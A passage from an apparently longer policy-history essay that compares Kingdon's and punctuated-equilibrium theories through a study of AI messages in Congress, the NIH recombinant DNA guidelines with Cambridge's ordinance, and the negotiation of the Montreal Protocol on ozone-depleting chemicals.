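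Downs argues that the public rarely stays engaged long enough to see a change through, although new institutions sometimes outlast its interest. Baumgartner and Jones put much more weight on those institutions. Attention to nuclear power faded after the enthusiasm of the 1950s, but the AEC and its congressional allies stayed in charge for about 20 years. So a short alarm can matter for a long time if it leaves behind an agency, a reporting system or a committee with a new jurisdiction.

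The two accounts also differ on when people discover the costs. If legislators learn them before they vote, the alarm probably fades without producing a law. If the costs appear only during implementation, the law already exists, and its opponents need enough votes to repeal it.

### AI before it had a policy monopoly

Much of the theory concerns how an established policy monopoly breaks up, but a new technology may not have one. Political scientists call the loose set of people who deal with such a subject a nascent policy subsystem. It has little history of legislation, no settled coalitions and often no agency of its own. Its participants do not yet agree on what the issue is, so there is no dominant image to overturn.

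German AI policy was still unsettled between November 2017 and November 2019. In 1,035 statements from newspapers, parliament and a government consultation, politicians, interest groups, experts and officials linked AI to somewhat different problems and policy instruments depending on the forum. The three debates moved closer together over the two years, but it remained unclear whether AI would get its own policy community or be divided among existing ones. People who give an early warning in such a field meet less organised resistance than nuclear critics did, but they have no obvious committee or regulator to take it to.

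Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, tested more directly whether outside attention moves politicians in the United States. Schiff collected about 4.9 million Twitter messages that used the hashtag #AI, 1,477 messages about AI from members of Congress and 5,773 *New York Times* articles, all from 2017 to 2019. Schiff used keyword lists to mark whether each one presented AI as a matter of innovation, ethics or international competition, then used weekly counts to test whether one group's attention rose along with another's. The main models, known as ARIMA models, account for how each week's figure depends partly on earlier weeks.

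When public messages about AI rose by one standard deviation, members of Congress sent about 1.5 more messages that week, against an average of 6.7. That is an increase of 22%. Influence in the other direction was only about 2%. The result depended on the subject:

| How the messages presented AI | Rise in Congress's messages | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| All AI messages | 22.4% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 20.2% | 0.015 |
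| Ethics | 13.1% | 0.149 |
| Competition | 3.7% | 0.733 |

Only the first two rises are statistically significant at the 5% level. A second method, which modelled the public, Congress and the newspaper together and tested for effects over the following two weeks, gave similar results.

The finding on competition is fairly clear, but the one on ethics is less so. Members of Congress sent only about two messages a week on ethics, so a moderate effect would be hard to detect, and 13% is not obviously different from 20%. People who post under #AI are also unrepresentative of the public. About 5% of their messages concerned ethics and 19% innovation, and a similar study of worried parents or workers might find quite different shares. An outside event, such as a product launch, could also have prompted both groups to post in the same week. Above all, posting on Twitter takes a politician almost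 no effort, so a response there shows much less commitment than a vote.

Schiff's other finding may matter more for warnings. The share of Congress's AI messages that discussed AI in ethical terms rose from almost nothing to about half in three years, while the share among the public's messages rose only slightly. Members of Congress were changing how they described AI, apparently without following the public.

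### A ready proposal or a new venue

Kingdon's theory and punctuated equilibrium overlap a good deal. Beyer and colleagues admit that researchers who use punctuated equilibrium remain vague about why attention shifts and mostly borrow Kingdon's policy windows to explain it. Shockley (2017), in *Policy Entrepreneurship and Policy Change*, goes further, calling punctuated equilibrium mainly a description of how policy changes, in which the entrepreneurs who are so important in Kingdon's theory are incidental.

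The two theories still lead to different predictions about a particular warning. Suppose scientists issue an alarm about AI when a complete bill is available and the politics look favourable, but the usual committee is in charge and most of its members still see AI as a source of economic growth. Kingdon's theory suggests that the bill has a fair chance, while Baumgartner and Jones's suggests that the result will be a minor amendment or nothing.

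Suppose nobody has a bill, but legislators begin to treat AI as a security problem, and a committee or state that had never dealt with AI claims authority over it. Kingdon's theory predicts that the attention will probably not lead to a new rule unless someone produces a workable proposal in time. Baumgartner and Jones's theory predicts that a large change has become much more likely, but not what the new rule would contain.

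The aviation law of 1958 fits Kingdon's theory better, since Curtis's plan was ready and the subcommittee chairman had been there for years. Nuclear power fits Baumgartner and Jones's, although the opponents needed a legal tool and were lucky that Congress had just enacted one for other reasons. A new venue tends to bring such tools. Judges can send a licence back, an attorney general can sue, and a state legislature can require disclosure within its borders. Moving AI bills to California and New York was therefore likely to affect what they required as well as whether they passed.

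## Recombinant DNA, 1973–1982: scientists who wrote their own rules

Opponents of nuclear power used a general environmental law that Congress had passed for other reasons. The molecular biologists who first worried about recombinant DNA had a more convenient option in the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a federal agency that already funded much of their research. By 1976, they and the NIH had turned a vague fear about laboratory germs into detailed rules. Congress then tried and failed to extend the rules to everyone.

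### The pause of 1974

In June 1973 about 140 molecular biologists met privately in New Hampshire for a Gordon Conference. One of them, Herbert Boyer, described his new work with Stanley Cohen on joining DNA from different sources. The group voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to examine the risks, according to Time's *Doomsday*. The academy chose Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, to lead a committee. Berg's laboratory had joined DNA from a monkey virus and a bacterial virus in 1972.

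The committee published its reply, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), in *Science* on 26 July 1974. It explained that researchers usually copied the joined DNA in *E. coli*, a bacterium that commonly lives in the human gut and can swap genes with bacteria that cause disease. The committee asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including cancer-causing ones, to DNA that could copy itself in a new host.

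The eleven signers also asked the director of NIH to consider setting up a committee to study the hazards and write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early in 1975. They acknowledged that they were responding to "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

This was more than a bare alarm. The signers left most of the policy content blank, but they said who should fill it in. Their one immediate request was narrow enough that any biologist could tell whether an experiment was on the list. (The 2023 open letter on AI also called for a pause, but assigned the drafting to no existing agency.)

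### Asilomar and the drafting committee

About 150 people came to the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975, among them 52 foreign scientists, 16 journalists and four lawyers. They had to decide whether to end the pause and on what terms. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended that most of the work resume, with containment that matched the estimated risk as closely as possible.

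The scientists described four levels of containment, from minimal to high. The low level, for example, banned sucking liquid into a pipette by mouth, while the high level required air locks and showers. They still wanted to defer some experiments, such as those with DNA from highly dangerous germs. They expected to be wrong about some things, and wrote that protection should be strictest at the start and change as the evidence improved.

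The National Institutes of Health (NIH) had created its advisory committee in October 1974, and the committee first met right after Asilomar. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976) describes how the committee wrote the guidelines. A subcommittee under David Hogness, who had signed the 1974 letter, wrote a draft, and the full committee revised it in July 1975. Many critics wrote in, most of them to complain that the revised draft was too lax. A second subcommittee produced another version, and in December the full committee compared all three texts line by line and voted on each item.

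Donald Fredrickson, the director of NIH, then held a public meeting with advisers from law, ethics, consumer affairs and environmental work. The guidelines he issued on 23 June 1976, sixteen months after Asilomar, were stricter than the conference had proposed.

### Turning a fear into a table

The guidelines replaced the general question "is this dangerous?" with two scales. *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) explains both. Maxine Singer had co-chaired the 1973 meeting and helped organise Asilomar.

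The first scale, physical containment, ran from P1 to P4. P1 meant ordinary good practice in a microbiology laboratory. P2 added limits on access and safety cabinets for work that released droplets into the air. P3 required air pressure lower than in the surrounding building, so that air flowed inward. P4 required an isolated facility with air locks, showers and waste sterilisation.

The second scale, biological containment, measured how poorly the organism would survive if it escaped. EK1 covered K12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli* that does not usually settle in the human gut, and the standard carriers for inserting DNA into it. EK2 required scientists to weaken the strain or the carrier genetically and show in laboratory tests that the inserted DNA would almost never survive outside special conditions. EK3 required further tests in animals and other relevant environments.

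A scientist could then look up the combination for a given experiment. These were the main requirements for a "shotgun" experiment, which copied a mixture of fragments from an organism's entire DNA:

| Source of the DNA | Required containment |
|---|---|
| Primates | P4 with EK2, or P3 with EK3 |
| Other mammals and birds | P3 with EK2 |
| Cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 with EK2 |
| Plants and simple organisms such as yeast | P2 with EK1 |
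| The same, if they cause disease or make toxins | P3 with EK2 |

The guidelines adjusted containment requirements in fixed steps. If a researcher purified a fragment of bird DNA to 99% and showed that it had no harmful genes, the requirement fell by one level on either scale, to P2 with EK2 or P3 with EK1. The guidelines also banned several kinds of experiment, including any deliberate release of modified organisms into the environment.

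The ranking rested on the assumption that DNA from animals closer to humans was more likely to include genes that would work in a person or viruses that could infect one. Nobody had measured this, and NIH conceded that confidence in the guidelines "rests essentially upon the judgment of scientists". In Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976), a group of Boston critics called the ranking subjective. They argued that if it was wrong, residents might be in more danger from the low-ranked experiments, because those had almost no physical barriers.

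Still, two biologists who disagreed about the danger of bird DNA could find the same laboratory requirements in the table. Like a compute threshold for AI models, the table relied on something a person could determine before starting work. The table could also restrict research without banning it. In January 1977 nobody had yet submitted an EK3 system for approval, so most shotgun work with primate DNA needed a P4 laboratory, and few existed.

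### Enforcement through grants

NIH needed no new statute because it made the rules a condition of its funding. It issued them under its general research powers in the Public Health Service Act, and it could end the funding of anyone who did not comply. In its 1976 announcement, NIH said it would send the rules to all its roughly 25,000 grantees and contractors.

Most of the checking also used existing procedures. Grant applicants had to estimate the hazard and state the containment level. A university committee certified the laboratory, and the NIH panels that already judged the science also reviewed the safety plan. By January 1977 the National Science Foundation, the Defense Department, NASA and the government's energy research agency had said they would apply the same rules to their grantees.

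Fredrickson issued the guidelines before completing the review normally required first under the National Environmental Policy Act, the law used against nuclear plants. He argued that a delay would make an escape of recombinant organisms more likely.

Inspection was weak, however. Chira's *Red Tape and DNA* describes a Harvard researcher accused in 1977 of doing experiments that required a higher containment level than his laboratory had. NIH learned of the case from a local citizen before Harvard reported it. Harvard's medical school and NIH later found that he had essentially followed the guidelines but lacked NIH approval for the experiments. The larger gap was that companies using their own money did not have to follow the rules.

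### Cambridge copies the rules

On the day Fredrickson released the guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on Harvard's plan for a special laboratory. The city's mayor, Alfred Vellucci, disliked the university and had once proposed turning Harvard Yard into a parking lot, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. At a second hearing on 7 July, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium, which it later extended. The moratorium covered only experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment, so the council was already using NIH's categories to decide what to stop.

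The council also set up a review board of citizens, none of them a research scientist. The board heard about 75 hours of testimony and unanimously concluded that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than NIH's. On 7 February 1977 the council voted 9–0 to pass the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977).

The ordinance bound everyone in the city, including private companies, to the NIH guidelines. It banned work above P3 with EK2 and created a city committee that could visit laboratories. The fine for a violation was $200 a day, and the city's health commissioner could close the laboratory. If NIH later lowered the containment required for an experiment, the city committee had to approve the change before it applied in Cambridge.

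The council could do all this in under eight months because the hardest part, deciding which experiment needed which precaution, had already been done and published. Cambridge added the coverage, the inspectors and the penalty. Five other municipalities and the states of Maryland and New York also passed their own rules, according to Spivak, Cohen and Adashi (2017) in *Germ-Line Gene Editing and Congressional Reaction in Context*.

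### Why the bills in Congress died

Senator Edward Kennedy had complained that the scientists at Asilomar were making public policy in private. The Senate passed his bill for a commission to study biomedical research in May 1976, but it died in the House. In April 1977 Fredrickson (1977), in *Summary Statement on Recombinant DNA Technology*, told a Senate subcommittee that government lawyers had examined four existing statutes, on subjects such as workplace safety and toxic substances, and that these did not clearly cover all the research, even in combination. His interagency committee therefore recommended a new law that would register projects and license laboratories.

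Kennedy's new bill, S. 1217, went further. It would have created a federal commission with inspectors and fines of up to $10,000 a day, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*. Six of the eleven commissioners had to be non-biologists. Many researchers had wanted a uniform national law that spring, but they opposed this one.

In 1977 Sullivan reported in *Legislative the Laboratories* that, as the legislation advanced, some of the scientists who had raised the alarm were concluding that the work was safe. They now lobbied against the legislation's strictest provisions.

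The best inside account is *The Recombinant DNA Act* by Burke Zimmerman, a House staff member who worked on a simpler bill in 1978. He wrote that Congress, the White House, NIH and most scientists had always agreed on the NIH standards and on extending them to everybody. The 1977 bills stalled on administrative details, which gave opponents many points to fight over and attracted numerous amendments.

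Zimmerman also explained why Congress could not simply make the guidelines binding on everyone. The guidelines assigned responsibilities through the grant process, and a company without a grant had no application for NIH to review. So the bill had to add inspections, a $5,000 civil penalty and a power to seek court orders.

The worst dispute was over whether federal law should override local rules. After its experience with Cambridge, Harvard wanted a strong override. It joined two other universities in a group called Friends of DNA, which hired a lobbyist and sent a newsletter to about 75 universities. Environmental groups opposed the override, as did Kennedy, who wanted cities to be free to set stricter rules. Senate aides told Chira that Kennedy's bill would probably not pass without some form of override.

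In May 1978 Kennedy and Senator Adlai Stevenson III tried to bypass Congress by asking the health secretary to consider imposing the guidelines under his existing power to control communicable disease. The department replied that this might exceed his authority. Zimmerman thought the move was legally workable, but reported that many people feared the precedent it would set.

S. 1217 and the simpler House bill, H.R. 11192, cleared their committees but never reached the floor. Spivak and colleagues count 14 distinct bills from mid-1976 to the end of 1978, none of which became law. They suggest that the technology's promise may have outweighed the worries. In September 1978 Genentech announced that it had made human insulin with the technique. Zimmerman instead blames disputes over procedure, but he was defending his own bill and had reason to stress how much everyone agreed. Both causes probably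 mattered, since a bill stalled over details needs some urgency to revive it, and the urgency was fading. Even a 1980 bill that would only have required people outside the guidelines to notify the government did not pass.

### The rules loosen

By the time Congress gave up, NIH was already relaxing the guidelines. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for Congress, describes the changes. A revised version with a set procedure for further amendments took effect in December 1978. In January 1980 NIH lowered containment for many experiments with *E. coli* K12, the host in about 80% of all studies, and in July 1981 it exempted research with that strain.

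In April 1981 David Baltimore, a signer of the 1974 letter, and Allan Campbell proposed turning the remaining rules into a voluntary code with no penalties. In February 1982 the committee instead voted 17–3 to loosen the rules but keep them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding. The rules still did not bind companies, though Johnson reports that most had decided to comply voluntarily. No federal agency had clear authority to check them all.

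Jonathan King, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, accused NIH in 1978 of weakening the rules "without any scientific criteria whatsoever". A lobbyist for Friends of the Earth suspected that NIH wanted to soften them before a statute made them binding. NIH denied this and said the proposals predated the bill. The order of events gave King's criticism some support. The first request in the 1974 letter to NIH was for an experimental programme to measure the hazards, but NIH published its plan for a risk-assessment programme only in April 1979, after the first major relaxation of the rules.

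However, no known accident contradicted the scientists' lower estimates of the risk, and the Asilomar statement had said from the start that the rules might loosen. NIH was still reissuing the guidelines in 1994.

### What the scientists left out

Critics object most to the limits on what participants at Asilomar could discuss. Susan Wright, who wrote *Molecular Politics*, a history of the controversy, argues that the organisers designed the conference to support an earlier decision to have NIH write the controls. In an email quoted in Biosafety Now's *Spineless again*, she says they therefore had to exclude discussion of future military, industrial and medical uses. Seven months before the meeting, Berg's committee had asked NIH to write guidelines, which fits her account. Sheldon Krimsky, who sat on the Cambridge review board, argued in *Genetic Alchemy* (1982) that scientists had reduced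 a broad social question to a technical one about laboratory safety.

Biological weapons were the clearest omission. According to South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025), the organisers knew many participants worried about germ warfare but ruled the subject out on the grounds that the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already covered it. An American government lawyer confirmed that reading to Baltimore in July 1975. The NIH committee relied on the same reading in June 1982, when it declined to add a ban on weapons work to the guidelines.

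The convention prohibited such weapons but had no inspectors. The Soviet Union, which had signed it, sent three scientists to Asilomar while planning secret weapons research with recombinant DNA. Governments addressed deliberate misuse much later, in the rules on dangerous pathogens that began in the 1990s.

Defenders accept much of this history but judge it differently. Many of the original leaders returned to Asilomar in 2000 with historians, ethicists and officials. In Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), a non-scientist who attended both meetings recalls that those at the second agreed the first had succeeded only because its organisers deliberately narrowed the questions. Berg argued in *Nature* in 2008 that having journalists present had increased public trust. He also thought agreement had been easier because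 most of the researchers worked in public institutions rather than companies.

Debate over Asilomar resumed around its 50th anniversary in 2025. In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) argues that Asilomar's legacy lies more in its model of scientists governing themselves than in any specific rule. The anniversary meeting had a broader agenda than the 1975 one, with five themes that included biological weapons. According to *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (2025), a report from the meeting in the Los Angeles Review of Books, participants' interests were too varied for a single focused debate like the one in 1975.

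The Cambridge board does not fully fit the claim that scientists kept control through a narrow agenda. Its members had no research to protect, and they still endorsed nearly the same safety rules. But they too were asked about safety. A group that was asked whether companies should own modified organisms, or whether armies would use them, might have wanted quite different rules. Limiting the question to safety made agreement possible in sixteen months, but the subjects left out got no equivalent of the P and EK scales.

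### Two theories, two outcomes

Kingdon's theory explains the guidelines fairly well. Much of the solution existed before the problem, since laboratories had long used air locks and safety cabinets for known germs, and the four P levels roughly followed those that the federal Center for Disease Control already recommended. The main new element was the deliberately weakened bacterium. Berg acted first as a problem broker and then as a policy entrepreneur. The politics were simple because one director could adopt the rules with his department's approval.

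Kingdon's theory explains the bills less well. By early 1978 there was a recognised problem, a detailed text, support from NIH and sponsors in both chambers. Kingdon's explanation would be that the politics were not ready, which is hard to distinguish from saying that the bills failed. The distinction between agenda and decision windows helps more, because the bills reached the decision stage and failed there, in bargaining over who could overrule a city.

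Punctuated equilibrium better explains the difference between the two outcomes. NIH and the biologists it funded resembled a policy monopoly, supported by an image of research as the source of new medicines. Fredrickson faced little institutional friction, while a bill had to get through several committees and two chambers. Four congressional committees held extensive hearings in 1977, but no bill got a floor vote, as the theory predicts. NIH also made small concessions, such as adding 14 members to its committee in December 1978, six of them non-biologists. When critics found a new venue in Cambridge, they got a binding law.

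But that theory does not predict what the law contained. Cambridge's council adopted nearly all of the NIH guidelines, though it had no obligation to the biologists.

Neither theory gives much weight to the pause. The scientists had stopped experiments they badly wanted to do, and they needed agreed rules to start again, so those with the most expertise had a reason to settle the details quickly. Once the work had resumed, the only thing many of them still needed from Congress was protection from local rules, and when they could not get that, they could manage without a statute.

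## The ozone layer, 1974–1990: from a hypothesis to a schedule of cuts

The biologists at Asilomar could stop their own experiments, but the chemists who first warned about the ozone layer could not remove the danger themselves, because it came from spray cans, refrigerators and foam that other people made and sold. No single government could remove it either, because the gases spread through the whole atmosphere whichever country released them. The warning took thirteen years to lead to a treaty limiting the gases, and for part of that time it seemed to be fizzling out.

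### A hypothesis and a ban on spray cans

In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published a short paper in *Nature* on chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs. These gases react with almost nothing, which made them useful in industry and also meant that nothing near the ground destroyed them. Molina and Rowland calculated that they would last 40 to 150 years, long enough to drift up into the stratosphere. Ultraviolet light would break them apart there and free chlorine atoms, which would attack ozone, the gas that blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation:

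Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second reaction gives back the chlorine atom used up in the first, so one atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. The damage would keep growing for some time after emissions fell, because the gases rise slowly. Nobody had yet observed any ozone loss. The paper called for better estimates and proposed no rule.

The American company DuPont dominated the CFC market, with nearly a quarter of the world's production capacity. It asked Congress to wait two or three years for more research, and promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment. Shoppers and retailers' suppliers acted sooner. Johnson Wax announced in 1975 that it would give up CFCs in its aerosols, and other consumer brands followed (Maxwell and Briscoe 1997, *There's Money in the Air*). Oregon also banned CFC aerosols.

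Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1977. The new section 157(b) let the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulate any substance that "in his judgment may reasonably be anticipated to affect the stratosphere", if the effect might endanger public health or welfare. The agency had to consider cost and feasibility, but it did not have to prove that any ozone had been lost.

In March 1978 the EPA and the Food and Drug Administration banned CFCs in all but "essential" aerosols. Aerosols had accounted for more than half of American CFC use, and the use of CFCs in aerosols fell by about 95%, according to the EPA's proposed rule *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (Federal Register, December 1987). The ban was easy to write because spray cans had cheap alternatives and a regulator could describe the banned product in a sentence. There was no ready replacement for the CFCs used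 in refrigerators, insulating foam and electronics cleaning.

### The stall of the early 1980s

In October 1980 the EPA published a notice that it was considering an immediate freeze on the production of certain CFCs, with permits that companies could trade. It took no further action for years.

The National Academy of Sciences had predicted an eventual ozone loss of about 16%, but its reports of the early 1980s lowered the estimate to between 2% and 4%. Atmospheric models could now include other gases, some of which, such as carbon dioxide and methane, might offset part of the damage. World use of CFCs was roughly flat, partly because of a recession. The Reagan administration was less sympathetic to new regulation than its predecessor. DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes because customers would not pay more for a new chemical while the old one remained on sale.

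Talks under the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) continued, and in March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. The convention committed them to cooperate on research and monitoring and to share information. It set no limits on any chemical, but it gave them a procedure for adding a protocol with limits later.

Two months later, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Nature* that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40% since the late 1970s. No model had predicted this "ozone hole". Researchers did not yet know whether chlorine or some natural process had caused it.

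### A deadline without a decision

By then the EPA was already in court, because the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, had sued in November 1984 to make the agency regulate. Two State Department lawyers, Colson and Kennedy (1987), explained the case in *Evaluation of Litigation Risks in Relation to Government Decisions on the Regulation*.

The NRDC based its argument on the EPA's own 1980 notice, which had called CFC emissions a significant and increasing threat to health. The group argued that if the agency believed this, section 157 required it to issue a rule. The notice had no legal effect when the EPA published it, but it had become evidence of that duty.

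The two sides settled. In May 1986 a federal judge ordered the agency to propose a regulation, or explain why it would not, by 1 May 1987 and to make a final decision by 1 November. The court later moved the dates to 1 December 1987 and 1 August 1988. The order did not require a particular decision, but the lawyers advised in June 1987 that if the EPA did nothing, it would probably lose the next case, because the record already contained statements that the risk of depletion was large.

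The court's deadline meant that opponents of regulation had to compare a treaty with the United States acting alone. Officials started from that deadline in White House papers from May 1987, in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Domestic Policy Council Meeting re Stratospheric Ozone* (1987). They wrote that the United States accounted for only 27% of world use, so acting alone would not protect the ozone layer and would put American companies at a disadvantage. A treaty would impose similar limits on their competitors.

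### DuPont changes its position

CFCs had meanwhile become a poor business for DuPont. The aerosol ban left American producers with more factories than they needed, and inflation-adjusted prices barely changed for more than a decade. In June 1986, the month after the court order, two of the company's scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, began reviewing the science using the latest production figures. World output had been growing by about 5% a year since 1983. Almost every scenario they tested led to significant ozone loss. Senior managers agreed that production should not rise further, and in September the industry's lobby group and then DuPont announced their support for international limits.

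Maxwell and Briscoe argue that profit had much to do with it. DuPont's chemists had identified several replacements by the late 1970s, but these were either too toxic or too expensive to compete. New ones would require an investment of hundreds of millions of dollars and sell for five to ten times the price of the common CFCs. Only a government limit could create buyers at that price, and few companies had the skill to make the chemicals. Refrigerator manufacturers could tolerate the increase because the gas was a small part of a refrigerator's cost.

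The company's support had limits. It wanted a transition of 20 to 30 years, while the EPA pressed for about ten. In 1987 the company still argued that the science justified a cap but no immediate cuts. Steed believed that the United States would impose strict rules unless industry acted. Without the lawsuit, the commercial case for a treaty would have been much weaker.

### The argument inside the White House

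In November 1986 the State Department approved a negotiating position that called for a freeze soon, then scheduled reductions of perhaps as much as 95%, with regular scientific reviews. The following spring the Interior Department and the White House science office began to question it, according to a State Department memo. In *Domestic Policy Council Meeting on Protocol to Control Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*, Benedick (1987), the chief American negotiator, told his superiors that a cabinet-level meeting on 20 May had failed to resolve "deep agency divisions".

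President Reagan's economic advisers supplied one of the best arguments for the treaty. Using the EPA's risk assessment, they estimated that a freeze followed by a 20% cut would prevent about 992,900 deaths from skin cancer among Americans then alive or born by 2075. They put the cost at no more than $13 billion and the ratio of benefits to costs at about 100 to 1. A further 30% cut would prevent another 78,700 deaths. Its ratio of benefits to costs was lower but still seemed to justify the cut.

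These figures were less exact than they look. They rested on the assumption that people would not change their behaviour to avoid the sun, and on model projections almost ninety years ahead. But the ratio was so high that the conclusion for the first steps would have held even if the true cost had been ten times the estimate.

The EPA also compared the options with one another. The figures below are its projections of average global ozone loss by 2075, assuming that most other countries took part except where the table shows otherwise:

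| Policy | Projected ozone loss by 2075 |
|---|---|
| No controls | 39.9% |
| Freeze on CFCs | 6.2% |
| 20% cut in CFCs | 5.0% |
| 50% cut in CFCs | 3.2% |
| 50% cut in CFCs and a freeze on halons | 1.3% |
| 50% cut in CFCs by the United States alone | 20.4% |

Halons, related chemicals used to fight fires, contain bromine, which destroys ozone even faster than chlorine. Most of the benefit came from stopping growth. The table gave a strong reason to want other countries to join, but no special reason to choose a 50% cut over 40% or 60%.

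Reagan eventually overruled the objectors in his cabinet. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) credits Secretary of State George Shultz with blocking attempts by the Interior Department, the trade representative and the budget office to weaken the treaty. Lee Thomas, who then ran the EPA, told TIME that Reagan became especially supportive once it was clear that business backed the alternatives.

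### A common unit and a schedule

On 16 September 1987, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol. Its negotiators had to set one limit for eight chemicals of very different strength, in countries that made and used them in different proportions. They did it by giving each chemical an ozone-depleting potential, which is the damage a kilogram does compared with a kilogram of CFC-11. The text, as Britain's Foreign and Commonwealth Office published it in *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), lists these weights:

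| Group | Chemical | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| I | CFC-11, CFC-12, CFC-114 | 1.0 |
| I | CFC-113 | 0.8 |
| I | CFC-115 | 0.6 |
| II | Halon-1211 | 3.0 |
| II | Halon-1301 | 10.0 |
| II | Halon-2402 | 6.0 |

A country calculates its production, imports and exports by multiplying the tonnes of each chemical by that chemical's weight and adding up the results within each group. Consumption is production plus imports minus exports.

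Take an invented country that in 1986 made 40,000 tonnes of CFC-11, 44,000 of CFC-12 and 20,000 of CFC-113. Its weighted production was 40,000 + 44,000 + (20,000 × 0.8), or 100,000. It imported 5,000 tonnes of CFC-12 and exported 15,000 tonnes of CFC-11, both with a weight of 1.0. Its consumption was therefore 100,000 + 5,000 − 15,000, or 90,000 weighted tonnes. The protocol then imposed these limits for each twelve months:

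| Starting | Limit on Group I consumption | Invented country's limit |
|---|---|---|
| July 1989 | 100% of the 1986 level | 90,000 |
| July 1993 | 80% | 72,000 |
| July 1998 | 50% | 45,000 |

To make the first cut of 18,000, the country could give up 18,000 tonnes of CFC-12. It could also give up 10,000 tonnes of CFC-12 and 10,000 of CFC-113, because 10,000 tonnes of CFC-113 count as 8,000. Each government could choose its own mix. A country could not offset CFCs with halons, however, because halons were in Group II, which had a separate limit that froze them at the 1986 level from 1992.

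Production had separate limits, at the same percentages. A country could exceed them by 10% of its 1986 level, or 15% after 1998, mainly to supply developing countries. Because the baseline was 1986, no country could gain a larger allowance by raising output during the 1987 negotiations.

The weights were provisional, especially for the halons, and the protocol provided for their revision. They served the same purpose as the containment table for recombinant DNA, because two governments that disagreed about how bad the damage would be could still calculate the same number.

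In the United States, the EPA proposed giving tradable quotas to the companies that had made or imported the chemicals in 1986. Probably no more than 20 companies had done so, while about 10,000 firms bought directly from them. Regulating the suppliers made compliance much easier to check than regulating the buyers. It also risked giving the suppliers a windfall as scarcity raised prices, and Congress later recovered some of that windfall with a tax.

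### Trade bans, reviews and a missing penalty

A country that stayed out of the treaty could have gone on selling cheap CFCs or goods made with them. The protocol therefore required members to ban imports of the chemicals from non-members within a year of its entry into force. Members then had to list products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and ban imports of those too. A non-member could escape the bans if the parties found that it was fully complying with the limits. The protocol could take effect only after at least eleven ratifications, from parties that accounted for two-thirds of world consumption. Enough parties ratified in time for it to start on 1 January 1989.

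Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person each year could delay the limits by ten years. The parties promised them help with technology and finance but did not specify a sum.

The most contested part of the schedule was what should happen after the first cut. In April 1987 the chairman of the talks had offered two versions of a further 30% reduction, one after six years if a majority of the parties voted for it and the other after eight years unless two-thirds voted to stop it. The negotiators chose the second approach and made the cut harder to block by requiring that the two-thirds also represent two-thirds of the members' consumption. Parties with just over a third of consumption could therefore keep the cut in place, and the United States had 27% of the world total.

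Starting in 1990, the parties had to review the limits at least every four years, after expert panels had reported on science, environmental effects, technology and economics. They could then tighten the cuts or change a chemical's weight by a two-thirds vote, provided that the majority represented at least half of their consumption. Six months after formal notice, the change bound every member, including those that had voted against it. The parties later used this power to lower the weight of methyl bromide, a pesticide, from 0.7 to 0.6 (UNEP, *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*). Adding a new chemical required a formal amendment, which governments had to ratify.

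The negotiators left enforcement mostly undecided. Countries had to report their own figures each year, but the Montreal Protocol set no penalty for missing a target. It required the parties to decide at their first meeting how to treat offenders.

### From half to zero in London

The scientific case became stronger soon after the delegates went home. Aircraft flying through the ozone hole in 1987 found high levels of chlorine monoxide, the ClO in Molina and Rowland's reactions. In March 1988 an international panel, with McFarland of DuPont as its only industry member, reported that ozone had already fallen by 1.7% to 3% over parts of the northern hemisphere, and by up to 6% in winter. Within about a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

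In June 1990 the parties met in London and agreed to end CFC production by 2000. They also had to settle the vague promise made to developing countries, which argued that rich countries used more than 80% of CFCs and had caused the problem. Without developing countries' participation, their growing use of CFCs could have undone the cuts. The industrialised countries agreed to set up a multilateral fund to help pay for the switch away from CFCs, but refused to make companies license their technology, which protected DuPont and its competitors. That year Congress also added a new title to the Clean Air Act, partly to carry out the treaty, according to JD Supra.

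In less than three years, the schedule's final step had gone from a 50% cut to a complete phase-out, partly because governments already had a unit of measurement, a baseline, a reporting system and a date for the next review.

### Why governments agreed

Scholars and participants disagree about what produced the treaty, and the argument is harder to settle because the negotiators formally set the ozone hole aside. Governments justified the cuts with models that could not reproduce the hole, the most alarming observation. The White House papers of May 1987 describe the hole's cause as "not established". In its rule that December, the EPA wrote that it had "de facto assumed" that the hole had nothing to do with CFCs or halons.

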